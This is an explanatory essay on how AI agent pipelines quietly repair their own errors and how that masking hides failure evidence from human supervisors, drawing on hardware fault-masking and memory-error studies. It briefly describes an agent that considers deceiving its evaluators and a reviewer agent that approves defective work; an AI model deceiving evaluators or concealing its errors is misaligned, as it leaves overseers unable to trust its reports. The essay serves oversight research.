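# Internal error correction in AI agent pipelines and the failure evidence it hides from human supervisors

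## How agent pipelines correct their own errors, and what a supervisor sees

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools. It queries a database, runs code or edits a file, then reads the result and chooses the next step. An agent pipeline combines one or more such models with a harness, the ordinary software that runs the steps. The harness passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results and applies rules for handling errors. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together, and anyone who relies on an agent is likewise relying on both.

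Tools time out, models reply in the wrong format, and sums come out wrong. Pipelines repair many of these errors before a person sees any result. The supervisor, who assigns the pipeline's tasks and is responsible for its output, gets better work and fewer interruptions. But the supervisor may never learn that anything needed repair, and engineers and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

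### The parts that do the repairing

The simplest repair is the retry loop, which repeats a step after a detected error, up to some limit. Google's *Announcing Genkit Middleware*, which introduces add-ons for an agent-building toolkit, describes a cycle that repeats until the model is done. The model produces output, the harness runs any tools the model called, and the results go into a new model call. Developers can attach a retry rule to every model call in the cycle. Ready-made rules also exist for tools. LangChain's *toolRetryMiddleware*, part of a widely used agent framework, repeats failed tool calls and can lengthen the wait between attempts.

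Resending the same request is suitable when a server was briefly busy. When the model's reply is at fault, the harness can add a description of the error to the next request. *Retry Mechanisms* describes how Instructor, a library that makes models reply in a fixed format, captures the validation error, turns it into feedback, adds that feedback to the prompt and calls the model again. Pydantic's agent library ends its feedback message with "Fix the errors and try again." Retry loops can also nest, with network requests retried inside a retried model call. Pydantic gives the upper limit on network requests as a product of four numbers, so if each number is three, one logical call can produce 81 network requests.

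A fallback is a substitute source, tool or method that the harness uses when the first one fails. LangChain offers one that switches to another model when the primary model fails.

A reviewer agent is a model that checks another model's work and can send it back before a person sees it. In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer described one that clicks through a newly built application as a user would, grades it on several criteria, and fails the work if any grade falls below a threshold. The model that wrote the code then gets detailed feedback and tries again. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that has its coding agent, Codex, request reviews from other agents and revise "in a loop until all agent reviewers are satisfied". Humans may also review the code but don't have to.

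Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, put all these sorts of repairs under one policy. Their harness classifies each error signal and picks a repair to match. After a timeout, it retries or switches to an equivalent tool. If output is malformed, it asks for a corrected version. If a checking step rejects an answer as unsupported, it gathers evidence and generates the answer again. Every repair draws on a budget of attempts, time and cost, and the harness first tries local repairs that use little of it. Escalation to a human is among the last resorts, for errors that no local repair can fix or when the budget has run out. Under such a policy, a supervisor learns only about the errors the system could not handle, unless someone arranges for the others to be reported.

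### One run, from both sides

Suppose a pipeline sends a sales manager a report every Monday on the past week's sales in four regions. The model writes a database query and the harness sends it. The database is busy with a backup and does not respond within thirty seconds, so the harness waits briefly and resends the query. This time the database returns the rows. The harness then prompts the model for the four totals in a fixed format that requires a number for each region. The model's reply gives South as "approx. 98k", which is text, so the harness rejects it and prompts the model again with the validation message attached. The second reply passes.

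The model then drafts the report. A reviewer agent recomputes the totals from the rows and gets $124,000 for North. The draft has $131,000 because it counted $7,000 of refunded orders as sales. North was the only region with refunds that week. The reviewer sends the draft back with a note, the model corrects the total, and the reviewer approves the second version. A one-page report arrives in the manager's inbox four minutes after the run began.

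| Stage | In the trace | In the manager's inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | Timeout after 30 seconds; second attempt returns the rows | Nothing |
| Totals | Harness rejects first reply (text in a number field), accepts second | Nothing |
| Review | Reviewer rejects draft (North includes $7,000 of refunds), approves second draft | Nothing |
| Delivery | Final report | North $124,000, South $98,000, East $141,000, West $87,000; total $450,000 |

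The trace, which records the agent's steps, tool calls and messages in one run, shows three mishaps that differ in how much they matter to the manager. The timeout reflects a backup schedule. The text in a number field is a formatting error that the harness can catch every time. The refund mistake is more serious, because the model apparently treats refunded orders as sales whenever they appear, and next Monday's report will be right only if the reviewer catches the mistake again. A manager who knew this would look at refunds first or have someone fix the instructions, but the report in the manager's inbox gives no reason to do either, because a run without any mishaps would have produced the same report.

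Even a trace can omit errors. Pydantic's library keeps the retry message in the message history, where a later reader can find it. Synaptic's *ToolRetryMiddleware*, a component from a small open-source project, recovers from temporary tool errors "without surfacing errors to the model". With such a component, the timeout in the sales run would be missing from the conversation as well, and a supervisor could find it only in a separate log kept by the harness.

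### Faults, errors, failures and four endings

Engineers had terms for most of this long before language models. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) call the cause of an error a fault. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure occurs when the service that reaches the user departs from correct service. They note that many errors never cause a failure. In the sales run, the busy database was a fault and the missing rows were an error, but there was no failure because the manager got a correct report. Which term applies depends on where one draws the system boundary, because a component's failure counts as a fault for the system around it. The database's failure to serve the pipeline was therefore a fault for the pipeline.

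Fault masking means correcting or outvoting an error so that the output looks as if no fault had occurred. For example, a computer may run three copies of a circuit and take the majority's answer. Designers of distributed computer systems call it "failure transparency" when users cannot notice failures and recoveries, and they count it as a merit. But masking can remove an error while leaving the fault that caused it. In the refund mistake, the review removed the error, which was the figure of $131,000, but the fault is still somewhere in the model or in instructions that never mentioned refunds.

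A run can end in four ways. The result may be right at the first attempt, or it may be right after the pipeline has detected and repaired one or more errors before delivery, which are called recovered errors. The run may also end in a reported failure, in which the pipeline reports to the supervisor that it could not do the task, or in a silent failure, a wrong or missing result that no signal reveals. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish signaled from unsignaled failures, but they reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. Suresh Babu and Agrawal use the term for wrong results that pass undetected, which is the case that concerns a supervisor of agents.

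In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 70 are right at the first attempt, 24 are right after recovery, 2 end in a reported failure and 4 end in a silent one. If no repair spoiled a correct result, the first-attempt error rate, the share of tasks that are wrong before any correction, is 30 percent. The delivered error rate, the share of tasks whose delivered result is wrong, is 4 percent. The manager receives 2 failure notices and 98 finished reports that all look alike. For this reason, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent System Operations* against equating task completion with task success. A repair can also cause a silent failure. If the database had stayed busy, the harness might have fallen back on a copy from Saturday night, without Sunday's orders, and the report would have looked just as clean.

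### What a supervisor decides

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little, calls a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the system's capabilities, leads to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of them, leads people to reject automation that would have served them well. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour it guides. Because reliance is what has consequences in supervision, a supervisor's trust is calibrated when their reliance matches the system's reliability on the task at hand.

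The sales manager uses that judgement to decide whether to check every total, one in ten, or none. The manager also has to decide what to delegate, because a pipeline that is good enough for a weekly overview may not be good enough to compute commissions, where a missed refund means paying the wrong amount. After enough bad results, the manager should stop the system.

Lee and See divide the information that can support such judgements into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). A finished report provides information about performance, and a trace adds information about process. Lee and See also argue that trust should attach to particular functions and circumstances as well as to the system as a whole. After fifty correct reports in a row, the manager has good grounds for trusting the weekly overview but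 cannot tell from those reports that refunds are the weak spot, which the manager would need to know before handing over the commissions.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents involving deployed agents and concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends critically on how the agent is configured, and not only on the model. They note that practitioners often have to choose between getting a report at the end of the task and approving every step.

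### Three claims inside one worry

The worry that self-correction harms oversight combines three claims. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

1. **Correction removes evidence.** This concerns systems and inference. Testing it means comparing what traces hold with what reaches the supervisor, and then working out how much of the difference one could infer from the delivered results anyway. If the manager could estimate from finished reports alone how often the reviewer misses a refund, the trace would add little.

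2. **Supervisors would use the evidence if they had it.** Only studies of people can settle this. The engineer at Anthropic certainly used it. In early runs the reviewer agent identified real defects and then approved the work anyway, so the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, over several rounds. That was a developer debugging a system under construction, though. A sales manager with forty other things to read might skip a line about a correction, or take it as a reason to distrust a report that is right.

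3. **Losing the evidence makes oversight worse than the alternatives would.** In the example of 100 runs, a pipeline with no self-correction would show the manager its errors by delivering them: 30 wrong or missing reports, where the self-correcting pipeline left 6. A pipeline that forwarded every trace might bury the refunds under timeouts. Reliability has a cost of its own, since people may check a system that seldom fails less than its reliability warrants, which researchers call automation complacency. The evidence that bears on this claim compares whole arrangements, by the failures that people catch and the effort it takes them.

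### Three answers

People who think error correction hides evidence that supervisors need argue that a good result doesn't show that the process behind it was sound. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this argument about benchmark tests in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A pass or fail score leaves out the agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning, and two runs can produce identical output even though one of them took an unsafe step. They argue that outcomes can't reveal some threats at all, in reply to the objection that outcomes are what ultimately matter. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gives the same answer as one that never considered deception. They write about evaluation before deployment, but a manager who reads only finished reports is also judging the process by its result.

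Others treat recovered errors as noise. Lopopolo's team, three engineers at first and later seven, merged about 1,500 agent-written changes in five months, and human attention was its scarcest resource. Under those conditions, Lopopolo writes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Advice on testing agents often leans the same way. Anthropic finds it often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends outcome-based checks for complex tasks because a model may take an unexpected but entirely correct path. None of them takes this view to an extreme. Lopopolo grants that the approach would be irresponsible where throughput is low, and the team treats an agent's struggles as a signal. Anthropic also tells developers to read transcripts, though it concedes that reading them by hand does not scale.

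Another group wants systems to correct errors and report the corrections. Suresh Babu and Agrawal's harness can log the error signal, the inferred cause, the action it took, how much of its budget it used and the result of the check afterwards. In the sales run, the system could add one line under the total to explain that the first draft had counted refunds as sales in North. Advocates still have to settle who reads which records. If the log is on a server that only developers open, the manager still sees no sign of the error.

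## Fault masking in computers: theory and field records

Computer engineers have deliberately hidden errors from users since the 1950s. Computer parts are simple enough for exact calculations and numerous enough for statistics, so engineers have worked out the drawbacks of this masking in more detail than anyone has for AI agents.

### Three modules and a vote

In triple modular redundancy, three identical modules do the same computation and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Let R be the probability that a module works throughout some period, say a month. Assume that modules fail independently, that a failed module always gives wrong answers, and that the voter is perfect. The system works if all three modules work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two work. Any one of the three can be the one that fails, so the probability of exactly two working is 3R²(1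 − R). The total is

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

With R = 0.9 this comes to 0.972, so tripling the module cuts the risk of failure from 10 percent to 2.8 percent.

If one module breaks permanently and nobody notices, the voter still receives two matching answers, so the output looks the same as before. But both remaining modules now have to last through the next month, which has probability R², or 0.81. The risk of failure is 19 percent, nearly twice that of a single module, because a fault in either one can leave the voter without two matching answers.

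| Risk of failure over the period | R = 0.9 | R = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| One module alone | 10% | 0.1% |
| Three working modules | 2.8% | 0.0003% |
| Three modules, one already broken | 19% | 0.2% |

With better modules, an unnoticed fault does more relative damage. At R = 0.999 it multiplies the risk by more than 600.

The textbook *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) shows how much the benefit of redundancy depends on repair. Its example is a plane with three engines that needs two of them to fly. Each engine runs for 6,000 hours on average before it fails. The first failure comes after 2,000 hours on average and the second 3,000 hours later, so the plane lasts 5,000 hours on average. That is less than a single engine would last, although the plane is far safer on a six-hour flight. The example then adds a mechanic who can climb out on the wing and replace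 a dead engine in an hour. If T is the average life of an engine and r the average repair time, the plane's average life becomes roughly T²/(6r), or 6 million hours. But the mechanic has to know that an engine is dead. If the replacement takes 100 hours because nobody notices the failure at first, the same formula gives 60,000 hours.

In the 1950s, John von Neumann showed that one can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, given enough copies and votes. He assumed that each part errs with a small fixed probability every time it operates, independently of the others. Under this assumption, a part that errs works as well as before at the next step, so the machine never uses up its redundancy and needs no repair. Real parts also fail permanently, and in the same decade Claude Shannon and Edward Moore, working on telephone relays, designed groups of four components that keep working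 when one sticks open or shut. Saltzer and Kaashoek object that a group of diodes wired this way masks failures without reporting them, which leaves no easy way to find out how many more failures it can tolerate.

In their 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking "will conceal a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy". They observe that practical designs generally combine masking with error detection, and possibly with fault handling, which keeps a fault from causing trouble again, for example by isolating the broken part. The sales run included no fault handling, so the refund mistake could recur.

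In the taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, permanent repair is a separate activity and usually needs someone from outside the system. They define corrective maintenance as removing faults that have produced errors "and have been reported". If a system corrects a fault's errors without reporting them, the fault never gets onto a repair list.

### Masking with a log

The usual error-correcting code in server memory stores a few extra bits with each word. The memory controller uses them to correct any single wrong bit and to detect, but not correct, two wrong bits. If one bit is permanently stuck, the code corrects it at every read, and programs get the right data. If a cosmic ray then flips a second bit in the same word, the code can no longer recover the data. A technician who then tests the memory by writing new data and reading it back will probably find nothing wrong, because the code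 again corrects the stuck bit. Saltzer and Kaashoek therefore want every fault-tolerant module to be able to report that it has masked an error.

Many servers also scrub their memory. While the memory is idle, a hardware scrubber reads through it and writes back corrected data wherever it finds a single wrong bit. This removes a temporary error before a second one can occur in the same word. Rewriting also helps with diagnosis, because an error from a cosmic ray disappears afterward, while an error from a damaged cell comes back. The machine counts corrected errors, and an operator can replace a memory module whose count passes a threshold.

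In the early 1970s, engineers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center misjudged a memory chip because their software did not log corrected errors. Saltzer and Kaashoek retell the story from Butler Lampson, one of the designers. The centre's first computer, MAXC, used a new memory chip of unknown reliability, so the designers added error correction. MAXC never reported a memory error. The designers took this as evidence that the chip was good, so they left error correction out of their next machine, the Alto workstation, and kept only error detection. The Altos ran flawlessly for several months. Then a new text editor filled the memory with more varied patterns than earlier programs had, and the operating system began to report frequent memory errors. The engineers went back to MAXC and found that its chips had been failing occasionally all along. Its hardware could report corrected errors, but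 its software logged only uncorrectable ones.

When the designers judged what they could trust and decided to remove error correction, they relied on a record from which error correction had already removed the relevant evidence. This is only one case, and a mild one, because the Alto's remaining check caught the errors. But it does show what the previous section said anyone worried about masking must show, which is that people would have used the hidden evidence if they had seen it. As soon as the designers saw the errors, they changed their approach and brought error correction back for the Alto 2.

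The Alto 2 also shows that a low error count can mislead. Its memory logged very few errors, and the designers credited the chip makers. About two years later, someone discovered that neither error correction nor error detection was working in one quadrant of every memory card. Users had not noticed. Saltzer and Kaashoek explain that a wrong bit often makes no difference, and that when it does, people may miss it or blame something else. The harmless errors give some support to people who regard internal errors as noise, but the others give users wrong results without their knowing why.

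An error log is also useful only if someone reads it. According to Saltzer and Kaashoek, fault-tolerant systems usually fail because errors grew unnoticed until they exceeded what the design could tolerate, and it is hard to motivate people to check something that seems to be working. Some people also have reasons not to want a log. Lampson suggests that personal computer makers leave out memory checks partly because users would blame the hardware vendor for a reported memory error but blame the software for random misbehaviour.

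Some current hardware repeats MAXC's omission. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of GPUs in the Delta supercomputer, leaves single-bit memory errors out of its analysis of recovery because the hardware corrects them without logging them. Four GPUs had errors that the hardware failed to contain, and one of the four accounted for 99 percent of those errors. The logs showed no other errors before them. The researchers suggest that several single-bit errors had combined to cause them, but could not confirm this without a log of single-bit errors.

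### What corrected errors predict

This logging is worthwhile only if corrected errors help predict future failures. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, tested this on most of Google's machines from January 2006 to June 2008. Each year about a third of the machines had at least one corrected memory error, and 1.3 percent had an uncorrectable one. After an uncorrectable error, Google shut the machine down and replaced the memory module.

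An uncorrectable error was 27 to more than 400 times more likely in a month with corrected errors than in a month without them, depending on the type of machine. Corrected errors in the previous month raised the probability by a factor of 9 to 47. Between 65 and 80 percent of uncorrectable errors followed a corrected error in the same month. By this measure, corrected errors are a strong warning of uncorrectable ones, and a supervisor who sees only crashes misses that warning.

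In absolute terms, however, a corrected error was a weak warning. The probability of an uncorrectable error after a corrected one was only 0.1 to 2.3 percent a month. If an operator replaced every module that had a corrected error, at least 97 out of every 100 modules discarded would have had no uncorrectable error that month. Statistical models that also included error counts and the state of the machine's other modules did not predict much better. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that replacing modules on this evidence alone might be worthwhile only where downtime is very expensive.

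Among modules with any corrected errors, the worst fifth produced more than 94 percent of the errors. The mean for all modules with corrected errors was tens of thousands a year, but the median was between 42 and 167. Cosmic rays would have spread the errors more evenly, so the researchers inferred that physical defects caused a large share. A decade later, *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) also found that a small number of servers had many of the corrected errors. An operator would therefore learn much more from a log that names the module than from a fleet-wide average.

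*M2-MFP* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses more detailed logs, collected from Huawei's cloud between January and September 2024, that record where in the chip each error occurred and which bits were wrong. Of more than 70,000 memory modules with corrected errors, more than 1,700, or about 2.4 percent, failed in those nine months. At regular intervals, for example every 15 minutes, a program checks the logs for dangerous patterns and alerts engineers when it predicts a failure. In a three-month trial on Huawei's systems, it achieved about a 15 percent improvement in a score that combines missed failures and false alarms. Huawei now uses it on more than 400,000 servers, and Lenovo (2025) sells servers with a similar function built in. The dataset contains only modules that had corrected errors, so unlike the Google data, it cannot show how much more likely they were to fail than modules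 without such errors.

The warning is weaker in high-bandwidth memory, which AI training relies on. This memory consists of chips stacked next to the processor. *Cordial* (Gu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 80,000 of these stacks on more than 10,000 of Huawei's AI processors. It counted a serious uncorrectable error as predictable if milder errors had come before it in the same part of the hardware. At the level of the whole processor, 175 of 418 cases (42 percent) were predictable. Operators would like to intervene at the level of a single memory row, because rows are easy to replace with spares, but only 4.4 percent of cases were predictable there. Most of these failures therefore gave no warning that a better log could have preserved.

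Gu and colleagues found a way around this by using the tendency of serious errors to cluster in neighbouring rows. After the first three serious errors in a section of memory, their method classifies the pattern and predicts which nearby rows will fail next. It also uses milder errors, but it can't make predictions until those first failures have occurred. For some faults, then, uncorrected errors are better evidence than corrected ones.

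*RangeGuard* (2026) describes how recent memory generations fix many errors inside the chip, before the data reaches the processor's own error correction. The processor then has fewer errors to handle, but it also counts fewer, unless the chip reports its own total. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, uncorrectable memory errors still interrupted the job 72 times, or once every 18 hours on average.

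Memory engineers have in effect settled the dispute about masking by giving users and maintainers different information. Schroeder and colleagues note that correction, if done well, is "largely invisible to application software", and nobody proposes to show a spreadsheet user the count of corrected bits. The people and programs that maintain the machines get those details. An agent pipeline's supervisor often has to be both user and maintainer. The sales manager who reads the report, for example, may also be the only person who would think to change the instructions about refunds.

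### Gray failure and retry storms

Hardware modules mostly either work or break, but large software services often keep running while partly broken. In a gray failure, a service is slow or wrong for its users while the monitoring program reports it as healthy. This can happen because the program and the users observe different things. Monitoring programs commonly rely on a heartbeat, a signal that a service sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. But Saltzer and Kaashoek point out that a service may fail so badly that it does nothing except send heartbeats.

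*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of gray failure to networks of agents. An agent in gray failure still answers messages in the right format, but it has become persistently worse at solving some tasks than it normally is. Possible causes include outdated memory, a failing tool, and a change in the underlying model. A single wrong answer does not count as gray failure, because healthy agents also make mistakes.

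The MeshHeal paper argues that the usual methods of correction, which are repeated attempts, debate among agents, and peer review, improve the answer to the current task but keep no record of which agent needed correcting. The same degraded agent therefore goes on producing bad work for others to fix. In MeshHeal, neighbouring agents score every output before anyone uses it. If the score is low or the reviewer's repeated scores vary too much, two reviewers discuss the output and replace it if necessary. The system also keeps a record of each agent's scores over many tasks. An agent that keeps falling short first gets mandatory review of all its work, and later gets only occasional test tasks that let it show it has recovered.

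On three sets of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions, the system answered 83.9 percent correctly while some agents were degraded, against 80.7 percent for the best competing system, and used less than half as much text. The experimenters degraded agents by replacing a strong model with a weak one, so the faults may have been larger and cleaner than many real ones. The experiment supports keeping a record of corrections, but because software reads the accumulated scores, it did not test what a human would do with such a record.

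Chen and colleagues also found masking in how researchers test such networks. Researchers often assign each agent a specialty in its prompt, then check whether the network sends each task to the right specialist. In a controlled study with five models, agents could often solve tasks outside their assigned specialty. The wrong agent could therefore still answer correctly, so scoring only the answers would have overestimated how well the routing worked.

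Retries can make a failure worse as well as hide it. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 900. A brief fault slows it down and a queue builds up. By the time the service gets to a request, the client has given up waiting and sent it again, so the service produces answers that nobody will use. If every client tries three times, 900 new requests a second become 2,700 attempts, and the service may stay overloaded long after the original fault has gone. Engineers call this a retry storm. Nested retries multiply the load further. Pydantic's limits, for example, can allow 81 network requests for one call.

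A retry is reasonable for each client, which can detect only that its own request went unanswered, but retries do harm when all the clients send them at once. Engineers reduce this harm by making clients wait longer after each attempt, adding a random delay so that they do not all retry at the same moment, and capping the share of traffic that can be retries. With a cap, some requests fail visibly, and the clients that receive these failures stop adding to the load.

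Errors can also be deliberate signals. An overloaded network device may discard a few packets to make senders slow down. Saltzer and Kaashoek warn that a receiver that reconstructs lost packets from redundant data can interfere with this signal, because the sender may never detect the loss and so may not slow down.

### Defences that decay

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, extended the argument from parts to people in 1997. Hazardous plants rely on defence in depth, several independent barriers between a mistake and an accident. Rasmussen argued that this protection makes violations hard to see. If a crew skips an inspection, nothing happens, because the other barriers hold. The crew saves time and concludes that skipping inspections is harmless. Another crew may conclude the same about a different barrier. Each shortcut is safe only if other barriers are working,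 and the crew taking it cannot observe those barriers. Since everyone is also under pressure to save money and effort, Rasmussen expected defences to degenerate systematically over time, until an ordinary mistake passes through all of them.

The US National Archives lost about 43,000 email messages over a weekend in June 1999, in an incident that closely fits this account. Saltzer and Kaashoek report that the agency had two defences, logs of all actions on the files and daily backups by a contractor. When managers investigated, they found that someone had turned off the logs because they slowed the system down, and that the contractor had never made the backups. Neither lapse had any visible effect until the files disappeared.

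Unlike the broken module in the voting system, this mechanism involves people removing the redundancy themselves, and they have reasons to do so. The same could plausibly happen in agent pipelines. A team whose reviewer agent catches nearly every error may write its instructions less carefully, or switch to a cheaper model for the first draft, and the delivered reports will look as good as before. But Rasmussen reasoned largely from accidents, where investigators find decayed defences because they are looking for a cause. Such cases show that decay happens and how it stays hidden. They don't show how often it happens, and they leave out plants whose barriers decayed a little and then held, or whose managers noticed in time.

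### How far the comparison with agents holds

The formula 3R² − 2R³ assumes that modules fail independently, but even hardware modules may not. In March 2000, a contractor boring a tunnel in Minnesota cut both the main and backup communication links of Northwest Airlines, which ran through the same conduit, grounding about 125 flights. The assumption is weaker still for software. Three copies of one program have the same bugs. Separate teams can write separate versions, but Saltzer and Kaashoek report that independence was hard to achieve in experiments with this method, because programmers with similar training make similar mistakes and misread ambiguous instructions in the same way. Some safety-critical systems, including the flight controls of the Boeing 777, have nevertheless used separate versions, apparently with success.

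Language models resemble the software case because different models also share errors. If the sales manager's instructions never mention refunds, three models may each report $131,000 for North, and the voter will pass on the wrong figure. If one model subtracts the refunds and gets the correct figure of $124,000, the voter will reject it because the other two agree. If the voter also flags the model that disagrees, as is good engineering practice, someone will then try to repair the model that was correct.

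Checking an agent's work is also harder than checking memory. A memory code tests whether the stored bits are consistent with each other, regardless of their meaning, and engineers can prove that it corrects every single-bit error and detects every double-bit error. Avižienis and colleagues use the term coverage for the probability that a technique works, given that an error has occurred. For a memory code, engineers can calculate the coverage for each kind of error and only have to measure how often each kind occurs. In the sales run, the harness could check just as strictly for text in a number field. No such proof exists for the refunds, because only a reviewer that understood the task could detect the error. That reviewer's coverage is unknown until someone measures it on drafts with known errors.

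A successful retry is also weaker evidence of a temporary fault in a language model than in computer memory. When a memory read fails once and then succeeds, an engineer has some reason to think that the cause was temporary. A language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so it may get refunds wrong, then right, then wrong again, while misunderstanding them the same way each time. A log that records only "succeeded on second attempt" would make a lasting fault look like a temporary one. To tell the two apart, engineers would need the log to record what the error was and on which kind of task it occurred, much as Huawei's logs record the row and bits of a memory error.

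A pipeline decays when its parts no longer fit the world around them, not because its models wear out as chips do. A fallback may point to a copy of the database that nobody updates any more, or a provider may replace the model behind a reviewer agent. Like the broken module, these changes remove protection without changing the output. Corrected errors might warn of them, but the memory studies do not establish that. Corrected memory errors predict failures because a few defective modules produce most of those errors. A log of an agent's corrections would be similarly useful if the agent's errors also cluster, as they would if most of the manager's wrong totals came from refunds. If the errors are scattered across tasks with no common cause, the manager can learn the error rate from the log but not what to fix.

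## What can be inferred from output that has already been corrected

A few small probability models with illustrative numbers can largely show how much the sales manager could work out from the finished reports without a log of corrections.

### Two pipelines with the same results

Let p be the first-attempt error rate and d the share of errors that a checker catches and repairs. Assume for now that repairs always work and that the checker leaves correct work alone. Only the errors that the checker misses reach the user, so

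delivered error rate = p(1 − d)

Pipeline A gets 2 percent of its tasks wrong at first, and its checker catches half of these errors. Pipeline B gets 20 percent wrong, and its checker catches 95 percent of them. Both deliver errors in 1 percent of tasks, so comparing any amount of their finished work would not tell them apart.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt error rate | 2% | 20% |
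| Catch rate | 50% | 95% |
| Corrections per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 190 |
| Delivered error rate | 1% | 1% |
| The same, if the catch rate falls by 20 points | 1.4% | 5% |
| The same, if the first-attempt error rate rises by 10 points | 6% | 1.5% |

Suppose a provider replaces the model behind both checkers and each catch rate falls by 20 points. A now delivers 1.4 percent errors and B delivers 5 percent. Each lost point of catch rate adds p times one point to the delivered error rate, so B's rate rises ten times as much as A's. If the tasks instead get harder and first-attempt errors rise by 10 points, A's delivered error rate rises much more than B's. A supervisor of B should therefore worry more about changes to the checker, and a supervisor of A about assigning harder tasks.

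A log of corrections quickly distinguishes A from B. After 50 tasks, B's log would contain nine or ten corrections on average, and A's would most likely contain none or one.

However, a drop in logged corrections can look like progress when the checker has become worse. B's corrections fall from 190 to 150 per thousand tasks when its checker gets worse, but they would also fall to 150 if the checker were as good as before and first-attempt errors dropped to about 16 percent. In that case, B would deliver errors in less than 1 percent of tasks. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the catch rate, for example by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the checker finds.

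False alarms also distort the count. If both checkers reject 5 percent of correct drafts, A's log will have about 59 entries per thousand tasks, and 49 of them will be for drafts that were already correct.

Rewriting correct work can also spoil it, which the simple formula ignores. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model this with four rates. Two of them describe the checker, which may accept wrong work or reject correct work. The others are the chance a that a rewrite fixes wrong work and the chance b that it damages correct work. If a share Q of the work is correct and the pipeline rewrites all of it, the share afterwards is

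Q(1 − b) + (1 − Q)a

If each round of correction fixes a fraction a of the wrong outputs and breaks a fraction b of the correct ones, repeated rounds move the share of correct outputs towards a/(a + b), whether it starts above or below that value. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the limit is about 86 percent. A pipeline that started at 90 percent would drop to 87 percent after one round.

In experiments by Wu and colleagues with small models on school mathematics, five compulsory rounds of repair raised the share of correct answers from 74 to 87.5 percent under favourable conditions. In a stress test with mismatched prompts, the same procedure lowered it from 70 to 11.6 percent. The checkers accepted about a quarter of the rewrites that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and an ordinary log would list these as successful repairs. Wu and colleagues note that nobody can observe the four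 rates directly in a deployed system. They estimate the two repair rates from up to 300 pairs of drafts, before and after repair, that someone has marked as right or wrong.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the manager has checked n reports and found no errors. If each report independently has the same chance q of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent once q exceeds roughly 3/n, so the manager can be 95 percent confident that the delivered error rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons reporting complication rates of zero use it for series of more than 30 patients.

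Fifty correct Monday reports, about a year's worth, put the limit at 6 percent. To lower it to 1 percent, the manager would need 300 correct reports, or almost six years' worth. Even then, the limit applies only to delivered errors and leaves p unknown. Pipelines A and B are equally likely to produce 300 correct reports in a row.

The limit is also an average over the kinds of weeks in the record. If one week in ten has refunds, the refund mistake could have occurred in only about five of fifty reports. Five correct reports are too few for the rule of three, but the exact calculation puts the limit for refund weeks at 45 percent. A good record on the weekly overview is therefore weak support for handing over the commissions.

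A clean record also depends on how thoroughly someone checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero events. If the manager would notice only half of all wrong reports, the upper limit on the error rate after fifty reports with no errors noticed doubles to 12 percent, and automation complacency would push it higher.

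When no failures have been counted, other information becomes more valuable. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should then use everything they know instead of falling back on a cautious upper limit. Corrected errors are an obvious source of such information, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, work out what they add.

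One example is an emergency shutdown system for an industrial plant. It has two channels running different software, and it fails only if both channels fail on the same occasion. In the black-box view, the assessor records only whether the plant shut down. In the clear-box view, the assessor also records which channel failed, including failures that the other channel masked. The assessor uses Bayesian inference, starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and revising these probabilities as results come in.

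In one example, a two-channel system shuts down correctly in all of 10,000 tests. An assessor who sees only these results can be 95 percent sure that the system's failure rate is below 2.9 in 10,000. If the assessor also has a log showing that one channel failed ten times and the other five times, never together, the limit drops to 1.8 in 10,000. The masked failures are reassuring here because the other channel passed each of those tests.

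Logged failures of single channels can also make the system look less reliable. With different starting probabilities and 4,000 tests, again without a system failure, the log shows 20 failures of one channel and 15 of the other. This raises the limit from 5 to 6.7 in 10,000. If the assessor's starting beliefs follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard mathematical form, the log changes nothing, whatever it contains. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that judging by output alone may lead an assessor to overestimate or underestimate reliability.

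This result counts against the assumption that a long list of corrections must lower trust. But it does not apply directly to agents, because the assessor of the shutdown system learns about every time both channels fail. In the sales pipeline, the equivalent is a mistake by the model that the reviewer misses, and nobody records those. The manager would know which mistakes the reviewer caught, but not how many there were in total.

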